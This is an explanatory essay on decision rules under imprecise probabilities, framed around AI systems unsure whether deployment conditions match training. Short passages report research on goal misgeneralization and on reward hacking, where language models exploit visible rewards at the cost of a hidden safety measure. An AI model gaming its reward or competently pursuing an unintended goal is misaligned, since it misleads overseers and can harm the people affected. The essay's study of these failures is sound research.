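# Robust decision rules for AI when evidence and training conditions are only partly known

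## Acting when evidence fixes probabilities only in part

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the standard theory, the agent has a probability for everything that matters to the choice, and it picks the option with the best average result. Often the evidence is too weak to fix a single probability and only narrows it to a range. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several rules for acting within such a range. They disagree about which rule is best, and some doubt that a rational agent should ever have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

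AI systems face this problem when neither they nor the people running them can tell how closely present conditions resemble those in training. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, and its record in training and testing is much of what anyone knows about how it will behave elsewhere. That record is a good guide when conditions are similar, but when they aren't, the system can be wrong while remaining just as confident.

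### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An agent whose credence in a proposition $X$ is $p(X) = 0.8$ thinks $X$ four times as likely as its negation. On learning some evidence $E$, and nothing else, a standard Bayesian agent moves from $p(X)$ to

$$p(X \mid E) = \frac{p(X \cap E)}{p(E)}.$$

To get from belief to action, treat each option as a function $f$ with a payoff $f(\omega)$ in each possible state of the world $\omega$. The option's expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is:

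$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega).$$

If the payoffs are measured in utility, so that each further unit is worth the same to the agent, this average is the option's expected utility. An option that yields 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The rule needs a value for $p$, but evidence may not always supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the claim that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to say why someone's credence in this should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. Such false precision is often harmless because the same option ranks first either way, but it does harm when the choice depends on the exact number.

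*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives a small example in which the evidence doesn't settle which bet is best. A coin's chance of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a safer one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected utility if the chance of heads is below 40%, the safer bet if it is between 40% and about 67%, and the bet on heads if it is higher. The evidence allows all three cases. Someone who assumes a single probability will get a definite answer, but that answer will depend on which probability they happened to pick.

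### Risk and ambiguity

A prospect is risky if its outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, and ambiguous if the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Economists also call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and about half of its last hundred tosses came up heads. Nobody has seen a second coin tossed, and it might have any bias. An agent with a single credence will probably assign heads a probability of one half for both coins, for the first because of the evidence and for the second because nothing favours heads over tails. The philosopher James Joyce describes the two cases as differing in the weight of evidence (how much there is) but not in its balance (which way it points). The number 0.5 captures only the balance. Yet many people would rather bet on the fair coin, and Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem depends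 on this preference.

Machine-learning researchers make much the same distinction under different names. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain even if one knew the right distribution, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which distribution is right.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dislike of ambiguity from a dislike of bad outcomes. An agent can guard against rare disasters by giving extra weight to the worst tail of a loss distribution, but that protects it only if the distribution is roughly right. If deployment conditions differ from training conditions, the estimate is least reliable in the tail. The paper's method therefore guards separately against tail losses and against having the wrong distribution. The rules compared here address the second problem.

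### Credal sets, lower and upper expectations

One way to represent ambiguity is to use a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. It is a non-empty, closed and convex set $P$ of probability distributions that represents a belief. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set that contains $p$ and $q$ also contains every mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. An agent whose credal set has more than one member has imprecise credences. For a question with only two answers, the set amounts to an interval, so the fair coin gets $P(H) = \{0.5\}$ and the unknown coin gets $P(H) = [0, 1]$.

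The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows Joyce's picture of a committee that, as a whole, represents what an agent believes. Each member has precise opinions consistent with the evidence. When new evidence comes in, every member who thought it possible updates by the formula above.

An option now has a range of expected values, one for each member of the set. The ends of that range are its lower and upper expectation:

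$$\underline{E}(f) = \inf_{p \in P} E_p(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \sup_{p \in P} E_p(f).$$

An option's lower expectation is its smallest expected value across the distributions in the set, and its upper expectation is the largest. The lower expectation is an average over outcomes, not the value of the worst possible outcome, though the two are equal when the agent knows so little that its set contains every distribution.

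The same formulas give lower and upper probabilities when applied to an option that is worth 1 if $X$ is true and 0 otherwise. These satisfy $\overline{P}(X) = 1 - \underline{P}(\neg X)$, so if an agent's probability for $X$ is at least 0.6, its probability for $\neg X$ is at most 0.4.

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) applies the earlier vocabulary to this picture, treating the randomness inside each distribution as aleatoric uncertainty and the extent of the set as epistemic uncertainty. The width of the interval is not a reliable measure of how little evidence there is, because conflicting evidence can also produce a wide interval. If one of two equally reliable witnesses swears that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails, the agent has a good deal of evidence and a wide interval. How to draw the boundary of the set is a separate question. Löhr and colleagues,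 for instance, let the set widen where few training examples resemble the case at hand.

### Three things that can be uncertain about training

Suppose it is uncertain whether a system's training is a good guide to its present situation. Training could be a poor guide in at least three ways, and evidence against one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ and distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In concept shift,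 the relation changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that good performance in training carries over to a new distribution only if the training and new distributions are suitably related. The training data alone can't establish that they are.

One approach is to detect the shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for prior-fitted networks, models that learn from millions of synthetic datasets and can then classify a new table of data in one pass. These networks can fail without warning when the data drift. The detector briefly retrains the last stage of the network to keep classifying a small set of familiar, labelled cases correctly while reversing its own answers on a new, unlabelled batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, these aims conflict and the error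 on the labelled cases stays high. If the data have shifted, the network is less sure of its answers, so the aims conflict less and the error falls. The detector therefore flags a batch when the error is unusually low.

In tests on 14 datasets, the detector matched or beat 15 alternatives on harmful shifts. Its false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen test level and $K$ is the number of calibration rounds on familiar data. With $\alpha$ at 5% and 99 rounds, the bound is 6%. The guarantee for catching real shifts is weaker, because the theorem covers only very severe ones. Its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it, though direct measurements on nine of the ten supported the mechanism behind it. If a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, an unlabelled batch looks the same as before, so the detector should raise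 an alarm no more often than it does when nothing has shifted. The absence of an alarm is a reason to lower the probability of harmful shift, but it doesn't determine by how much.

**Several rules may fit.** In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They repeatedly trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently in stress tests.

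Underspecification is a different problem from a bad dataset. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The best predictor on that training data has to use the ink, so every copy of the model should share the defect. In an underspecified case, one copy may be sound and another defective, and their held-out scores don't show which is which.

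An agent's training data can fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect coins in a series of game levels. In unfamiliar levels, it could still get through but no longer pursued the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure roughly as a system keeping the capabilities it would need for the intended goal in a new setting, but behaving in a way that fits a different goal. That goal also fitted the training data. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, often more than one that has simply lost its skills.

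**The reward a system trains on may not match what its designers want.** The designers build this reward, $\tilde{r}$, from human ratings, another model's judgements or automatic checks, while $r^\star$ stands for what they actually want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define reward misspecification as any failure of $\tilde{r}$ to preserve the ordering of outputs under $r^\star$. If a flawed grader gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, the ordering is lost, and the reward gives the system no reason to prefer the valid proof.

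Çağatan (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzle tasks with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Without any training on the tasks, the models scored high on the visible reward and fell short on the hidden measure. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap. A system with this fault would do the wrong thing even if deployment reproduced training exactly.

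### When none of the hypotheses is true

An agent that is unsure of its situation can try to learn about it, but whether learning helps depends on which hypotheses the agent can consider. A learning problem is realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. Otherwise the agent's model is misspecified. (Reward misspecification is a different fault, which concerns what the system aims at. A model can be misspecified even when the reward is perfect.) Updating only shifts credence among the hypotheses the agent already has, so if all of them are false, the agent can become nearly certain of the false hypothesis that best fits the evidence.

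Realizability is a strong assumption even for a simple environment. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why it tends to fail when the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. A strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may itself lie outside $H$. So even if Alice's strategy is in $H$, Bob's successful reply may not be, and Alice then faces an opponent that none of her hypotheses describes. More generally, the assumption works only if the learner is more expressive than its environment, which is not the case for an AI system that deals with people or with copies of itself.

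The usual response is to assume nothing about the environment and aim only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees, called agnostic, are hard to obtain outside supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, obtaining them usually takes an infeasible amount of data.

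Imprecise credences leave more room for error than a single number does, but they can still exclude the best-supported value. If an agent is sure that a probability lies between 0.6 and 0.95 and the best-supported figure is 0.4, the whole range is wrong.

### An example: proceed, trial or defer

A simple case makes the rules easier to compare. An AI system has a task, and $p$ is the probability that present conditions match those of training. A mismatch can be any of the three problems above: different data, a learned rule that fit only by chance, or a score that measured something else. The evidence puts $p$ between 0.6 and 0.95 but doesn't narrow it further.

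The system can proceed, run a staged trial on a small part of the task, or defer to a person. Proceeding has a utility of 10 if conditions match and −20 if they don't. The trial has a utility of 5 if they match and −5 if they don't, and deferring has a utility of 3 either way. If $p$ is the probability that conditions match, the expected utility of proceeding is $10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$, and that of the trial is $5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5$.

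| Option | Conditions match | They don't | Expected utility | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −20 | 30p − 20 | −2 | 8.5 |
| Staged trial | 5 | −5 | 10p − 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Defer to a person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each option's expected utility is linear in $p$, so its smallest and largest values fall at the ends of the range. The last two columns therefore show the lower and upper expectations, which are −2 and 8.5 for proceeding, 1 and 4.5 for the trial, and 3 and 3 for deferring. The options rank in opposite orders at the two ends of the range. Proceeding is the most exposed to the ambiguity, because a change of 0.1 in $p$ changes its expected utility by 3, compared with 1 for the trial and 0 for deferring.

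The two end figures omit some of the information in the set. Suppose a fourth option is to proceed after paying a pointless fee of 1. Its expectations run from −3 to 7.5, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for proceeding without the fee. Yet the fee makes the option worse at every value of $p$. Showing this requires comparing the options at each value of $p$, which some of the rules do, while others use only the end figures.

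The numbers are invented. The table also leaves out that the person the system defers to can make mistakes and that a trial may produce information that is useful later.

### What divides the views

On one view, the agent should settle on a single $p$, perhaps by averaging over the range, and maximise expected utility as usual. Maximin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility over that range. Minimax regret ranks them by the most each could fall short of the best available option. Rules based on E-admissibility or maximality use the range to rule out some options, and may leave several permissible. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends the worst-case approach to agents whose hypotheses specify only part of the environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*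 (2026) applies it to small learning problems.

The deepest disagreement is over whether evidence can leave a rational agent with a set of probabilities instead of a single credence. Those who think it can disagree about whether the agent should choose according to the least favourable probability in the set, and about whether a theory of choice has to settle what the agent should do. The remaining disagreement is partly practical, about which mistake is worse. An agent that relies on a single estimate may proceed when $p$ is really near 0.6, while an agent that guards against 0.6 may keep asking for help when $p$ is really near 0.95.

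## The case for a single probability

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational agent has exactly one credence in each proposition that matters to its choices. They accept that the evidence doesn't always make the number obvious, but argue that the agent has to act anyway, and that if its choices are consistent, it will act as if it had a single probability, whether or not it ever writes one down. On this view, an agent that settles on a range of probabilities hasn't finished working out what it thinks.

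### Savage's axioms

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known version of this argument in 1954, in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972). It starts from preferences instead of beliefs. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl is best if the egg is good but ruins the omelette if it isn't. Using the saucer means some extra washing-up, and throwing the egg away is safe but may waste it. The choice closely resembles the one between proceeding, running a trial and deferring.

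Savage then lays down seven postulates about the agent's preferences. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, go through them one at a time. In plain words:

1. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive: if it ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$, and $g$ at least as high as $h$, it ranks $f$ at least as high as $h$.
2. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act it prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
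3. The agent ranks consequences in the same order whatever it learns about the state of the world.
4. Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
5. It isn't indifferent between all consequences.
6. If it prefers one act to another, it can divide the states so finely that changing either act's consequence on any one part leaves the preference as it was.
7. If it ranks every consequence of $g$ at least as high as the act $f$, it ranks $g$ at least as high as $f$.

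Write $f \preceq g$ when the agent does not prefer $f$ to $g$. Savage's theorem is that the agent's preferences satisfy all seven postulates if and only if there is a unique probability $P$ over states, and a bounded utility function $U$ over consequences, such that

$$f \preceq g \iff \int U(f(s))\,dP(s) \le \int U(g(s))\,dP(s).$$

The agent need not know its own $P$ or $U$. An observer could in principle work them out from its choices.

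People who favour ranges of probabilities mostly reject one of the first two postulates. Rules that leave several options permissible drop the requirement that the agent can rank any two acts. Savage considered this and guessed that it would prove "a blind alley", though he said only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter. Worst-case rules keep the complete ranking but violate the sure-thing principle.

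The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known test of the sure-thing principle. It offers people two choices about a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first, one option pays \$500,000 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, \$2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and \$500,000 on the remaining 89. Most people take the certain \$500,000. The second choice is the same except that those 89 tickets pay nothing under both options. Most people then prefer a 10% chance of \$2.5 million to an 11% chance of \$500,000. But in each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same under both options, so by the sure-thing principle they shouldn't affect which one people prefer.

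Savage at first chose as most people do, then decided he had made an error and reversed his second choice. Pawitan and Lee point out that he could have reversed the first instead, since the principle only requires the two choices to be consistent. Savage compared his theory to logic, which people can use to detect inconsistent beliefs but not to decide which one to give up. For the same reason, his postulates don't determine what an agent's probability should be.

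The theorem also takes the list of states as given. The sixth postulate requires infinitely many states, so a problem with only two must be expanded, for instance by adding a long series of coin tosses. In principle, the agent should choose a single plan for its whole life, covering every state the world might be in. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a task for human beings. People instead consider only the states that seem to matter, which make up what he called a small world, and he could give no general rule for choosing them. An agent whose small world omits the actual state can satisfy every postulate and still do badly.

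An agent can also act as if it had a probability $P$ without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that an agent's preferences could satisfy the postulates while its actual beliefs were quite different from $P$, but favour reading $P$ as its beliefs on the grounds that this best explains its choices.

### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti earlier defended the laws of probability with arguments about betting. Suppose an agent will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if conditions match those of training, and 30 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if they don't. Someone can sell it both tickets for \$1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

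The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that if an agent's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that if the prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

The loss in the betting argument is only potential, since the agent can refuse to bet. A bookmaker could also reverse the bets and give the agent a guaranteed gain. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded the problem as a kind of inconsistency, which an agent could have without ever losing money. Savage preferred his own approach partly because the betting argument needs either tiny stakes or money whose value to the agent rises in proportion to the amount.

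The dispute over ranges depends on another assumption, that the agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell. Pawitan and Lee describe a game that produces such a price. John names a price for a ticket worth \$100 if some event happens, and Patrick then decides whether John buys or sells at that price. John is safest naming the price at which he is equally willing to buy or sell.

An agent with imprecise credences would rather have two prices, one for buying and one for selling. In the running example, it would buy a \$1 ticket on a match at 60 cents or less, sell one at 95 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Each bet it accepts has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in its set, so any combination of those bets does too. A guaranteed loss would have a negative expected value under every distribution.

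Dutch book arguments give a good reason for a single set of prices to obey the probability axioms, but a much weaker reason to have only one set. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that an agent with two prices for the same bet can pass up a guaranteed gain when bets are offered one after another. His argument concerns consistency over time.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, compared decision rules by how well they perform in each state. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved under weak conditions that if a rule isn't optimal under any prior (the probability distribution an agent starts with), another rule is optimal under some prior and does at least as well in every state.

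In the running example, the staged trial is never the best option, because deferring beats it when $p$ is below 0.8 and proceeding beats it when $p$ is above 0.75. Suppose the system instead chose at random, proceeding with probability 0.3 and deferring otherwise. It would average $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 3 = 5.1$ if conditions match and $0.3 \times (-20) + 0.7 \times 3 = -3.9$ if they don't. The trial yields 5 and −5, so the system can tell that it is worse in both cases without knowing $p$.

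If there are finitely many states, every admissible rule is optimal under some prior, but when the unknown quantity can take any real value, some admissible rules are not optimal under any ordinary prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) reviews these results. It then recovers a general equivalence between a slightly weaker notion of admissibility and optimality under a prior, by allowing priors that can assign infinitely small probabilities.

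The finite case is enough for many practical purposes, but the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use. Deferring is the best option at every $p$ below about 0.767. So an agent that defers because it considers only the lowest probability in its range meets Wald's standard as well as one that defers because its credence is 0.7.

### Averaging over doubt

If an agent can't decide between 0.6 and 0.95, a precise Bayesian will ask how likely it thinks each value is. Suppose it answers with a distribution $\mu$ over $p$. The expected utility of proceeding is then

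$$\int (30p - 20)\,d\mu(p) = 30\bar{p} - 20, \qquad \bar{p} = \int p\,d\mu(p).$$

Since expected utility is linear in $p$, only the average $\bar{p}$ matters to a single choice, and the agent is back to one number.

A precise Bayesian can also represent the weight of evidence with a single prior. Savage notes that someone can give a penny a probability of one half for heads on the first toss while being convinced that it is a trick penny that always falls the same way. After one head, that person becomes certain of another. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair stays at one half, and someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely moves to two thirds. All three would have accepted the same bets on the first toss, but they respond differently to evidence because they have different priors over the coin's possible biases.

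In the running example, if every value of $p$ from 0.6 to 0.95 is equally likely, the average is the midpoint, 0.775. Proceeding then has an expected utility of 3.25, deferring 3 and the trial 2.75, so the system should proceed. But proceeding beats deferring only if $30p - 20 > 3$, which means $p > 23/30 \approx 0.767$. Lowering the average by 0.01 would make deferring better than proceeding, and the evidence doesn't determine the average nearly that precisely.

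Treating every value as equally likely isn't neutral either, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose the agent spreads its belief evenly over the odds against a match, which run from 1 to 19 up to 2 to 3. The average $p$ is then about 0.748, and the agent should defer. If it spreads its belief evenly over the odds in favour, the average is about 0.88, and it should clearly proceed. Savage gives a similar case, in which an urn holds two white balls, two black balls or one of each. The probability of one of each is one third if these three possibilities are equally likely, but one half if the four possible sequences of colours are, and Savage didn't try to choose between these answers.

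Savage saw the false precision of exact credences as a real difficulty for his theory. In a footnote, he described a convex set of probabilities as a tempting way to represent uncertainty about them. A precise Bayesian might answer that when the third decimal place decides the verdict, the choice makes little difference to expected utility, since at 0.775 the two best options are only 0.25 apart. That is reassuring if the probability is slightly off, but if the best-supported value is 0.6, proceeding has an expected utility of −2 and deferring still has 3.

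Levi objects to the averaging itself. He argues that it makes no sense to ask how probable a credence is when the evidence merely permits it, because such a credence is neither true nor false. A hypothesis about a coin's physical bias, by contrast, is true or false, so an agent can have a credence in it. Whether Levi's objection applies to the running example depends on what $p$ is. If $p$ is a frequency, such as the share of similar deployments in which conditions matched, the agent can average over it in the usual way, though it still needs a source for $\mu$. If $p$ only summarises what the evidence supports, the objection seems harder to answer. Precise Bayesians tend to reply that the agent still has to act, and that whatever it does will amount to weighing the values of $p$ somehow.

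### When the prior leaves out the truth

A precise agent may also become very confident of something false. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. It starts with equal credence in each. A head is four times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are $4^{h-t}$.

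The difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tosses, so an imbalance of 10 is typical after 100. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the agent's odds for 0.8 are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. It will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth \$1 on heads, and will lose 20 cents per ticket on average. After 10,000 tosses, a typical imbalance is 100, which gives odds of about $10^{60}$ to one. If the tosses continue, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, so the agent will swing from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other while satisfying all of Savage's postulates.

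Some misspecified agents do much better than this. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and starts with every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, its probability for heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at one half, which is the best approximation the agent's hypotheses allow. If the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the probability never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent assigns a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run.

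Gelb's main example adds an opponent, Omega, a powerful predictor that knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can foresee how the bettor would answer each. Omega chooses one of the questions to ask. The bettor can answer yes, answer no or decline to bet, and gains \$1.10 for a right answer or loses \$1 for a wrong one.

Bob, a precise Bayesian, plays against Omega. He thinks all four combinations of answers equally likely, and he assumes that what he says has no effect on the truth. Whatever he believes about how Omega chooses, once he has heard the question, either yes or no must have a probability of at least one half. Giving the likelier answer has an expected value of at least $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$, so he bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In every other case, Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His actual expectation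 is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.1) - \tfrac{3}{4}(1) = -0.475$$

dollars per round.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, but the term fits poorly because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and Omega knows the answers. In John and Patrick's game, both players are supposed to have the same information. The example does show how a coherent agent can keep accepting bad bets that look good to him. Bob has a probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, but in that distribution Omega's choice doesn't depend on what Bob is going to say.

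Gelb contrasts Bob with Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian who keeps every distribution Bob might have adopted and judges each way of betting by how it does under the worst of them. Whatever pair of answers she plans to give, her set contains a distribution in which Omega picks the question she would get wrong. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

Bob has other ways to avoid the loss. If he answered by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't foresee, he would be right half the time and make 5 cents a round. He could also evaluate his whole plan for answering before the game, assuming that Omega will ask whatever he is going to get wrong, and see that he should decline. Gelb argues that Bob can escape only by assuming that his answer affects the truth, which requires an odd picture of cause and effect. That seems too strong if Bob chooses a plan in advance, because the plan then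 affects only which question Omega asks. The criticism works better if he decides after hearing the question.

### Broader priors, slower updating and model checks

A Bayesian will first say that the agent should have considered more hypotheses about the coin. If it had given a credence of just 1 in 1,000 to the coin being fair, then after the same 55 heads and 45 tails it would have considered a fair coin nearly 10,000 times as likely as one with a 0.8 chance of heads. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* warns of a related mistake, taking a tiny probability from a model at face value without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of some failure. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 10% chance of failure if it is, the overall chance of failure is about one in 1,000.

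Broader priors work very well when someone can write down a hypothesis close to the truth. In a discussion with Savage printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the statistician George Barnard observed that probabilities add up to one only if they take every possibility into account. This is hard to do when the possibilities are hypotheses about the world. An agent can reserve some credence for "something else", but this catch-all gives no definite probability to an observation such as a coin landing heads, so the agent can't update it by Bayes' rule. The true environment may also be too complex for any hypothesis a learning agent could compute.

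Tempered updating slows the agent's learning by raising each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so the coin agent's odds become $4^{\eta(h-t)}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, an imbalance of 10 gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of a million to one, and the agent's probability for heads on the next toss is 0.68 instead of 0.8. But after 10,000 tosses, a typical imbalance of 100 brings the odds back to a million to one. Shrinking $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ would keep the odds moderate, but the agent would learn more slowly if one of the hypotheses were true. The agent doesn't discover that the coin is fair in either case. It has also abandoned the standard updating formula, which Bayesians also defend with Dutch book arguments.

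In model checking, the agent compares its hypotheses with the data as well as with each other. If the chance of heads were 0.8, 100 tosses should give about 80 heads, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 55 is more than six standard deviations too low, and it fits the 0.2 hypothesis even worse. A simple check would therefore reject both hypotheses, even though the agent's odds for 0.8 over 0.2 had reached a million to one. Bob would also soon notice that he was winning a quarter of his bets when he had expected to win at least half.

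This is probably the most useful of the replies for an AI system, but it takes the agent outside the theory it was meant to defend. If a check fails, the agent has reason to distrust its whole prior and needs some other way to act, such as deferring to a person, until it has a better one. The agent can also check its hypotheses only against data it already has. A good fit to those data can hide differences that matter elsewhere, as it did with the models that D'Amour and colleagues trained. If the agent has never met the kind of mismatch that matters, its hypotheses may pass every check until conditions change, and passing does little to help it decide where between 0.6 and 0.95 its credence should be.

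## The case for judging options by their worst plausible expectation

If the evidence can't narrow the range of probabilities any further, an agent can keep the whole range and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across that range. Maximin expected utility chooses the option for which this lowest value, called the lower expectation, is highest. The case for this rule began with a simple bet on which many people, including some who knew Savage's axioms well, wanted to choose in a way the axioms forbid.

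### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people whether they would rather win \$100 if the ball is red or \$100 if it is black. He then asked them to choose between winning \$100 if it is red or yellow and winning \$100 if it is black or yellow. Most often, people chose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second.

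Let the prize have a utility of 1, and let $b$ be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maximin expected utility gives the common pattern, because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow. Maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution can't give this pattern. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black requires $r > b$, but preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires $b + y > r + y$, and so $b > r$. This holds however much the person values \$100, since all four bets have the same two payoffs. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because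 a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair and so shouldn't affect which one they prefer.

The lower expectations of a bet on black and a bet on yellow are both 0, but the lower expectation of a bet on black or yellow is 2/3. Lower expectations needn't add up as probabilities do. Here, fewer black balls always means more yellow ones, so the ambiguity that affects a bet on one of these colours doesn't affect a bet that covers both.

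Ellsberg put the choices to other theorists as hypothetical questions and gave them time to reconsider in light of the axioms. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Savage was among those who wanted to keep choices that violated the axioms, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. The group was small and informal, but its members were unlikely to have misunderstood the theory. A minority made the opposite choices and seemed to like ambiguity. Many later experiments have found the common pattern of avoiding ambiguity, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some in which it was rarer than people usually suppose.

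Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that this pattern may instead come from a habit that serves people well elsewhere, suspecting that anyone who offers a bet has arranged the odds. A game-theoretic model with ordinary precise probabilities can then produce the same choices. If this explanation is right, we learn less from the urn about how to handle missing evidence than about how to deal with strangers who offer bets. The suspicion would also be misplaced here, since the same urn can't be short of black balls for the first choice and short of yellow balls for the second.

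Maximin expected utility evaluates each bet at a different composition of the urn. Ellsberg thought people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. He didn't consider them pessimists, because they don't expect the worst.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Savage showed which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler did the same for the worst-case rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; final version 1989).

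Their setting differs slightly from Savage's in that an act assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known probabilities instead of a definite outcome. The ambiguity is about which state occurs, while the lotteries involve only ordinary risk. Because acts yield lotteries, they can be mixed. The mixture $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)g$ gives, in every state, the lottery from $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and the lottery from $g$ otherwise.

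Four of the six axioms are routine. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. If it prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse. If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, it is at least as good overall. Finally, the agent prefers at least one act to another.

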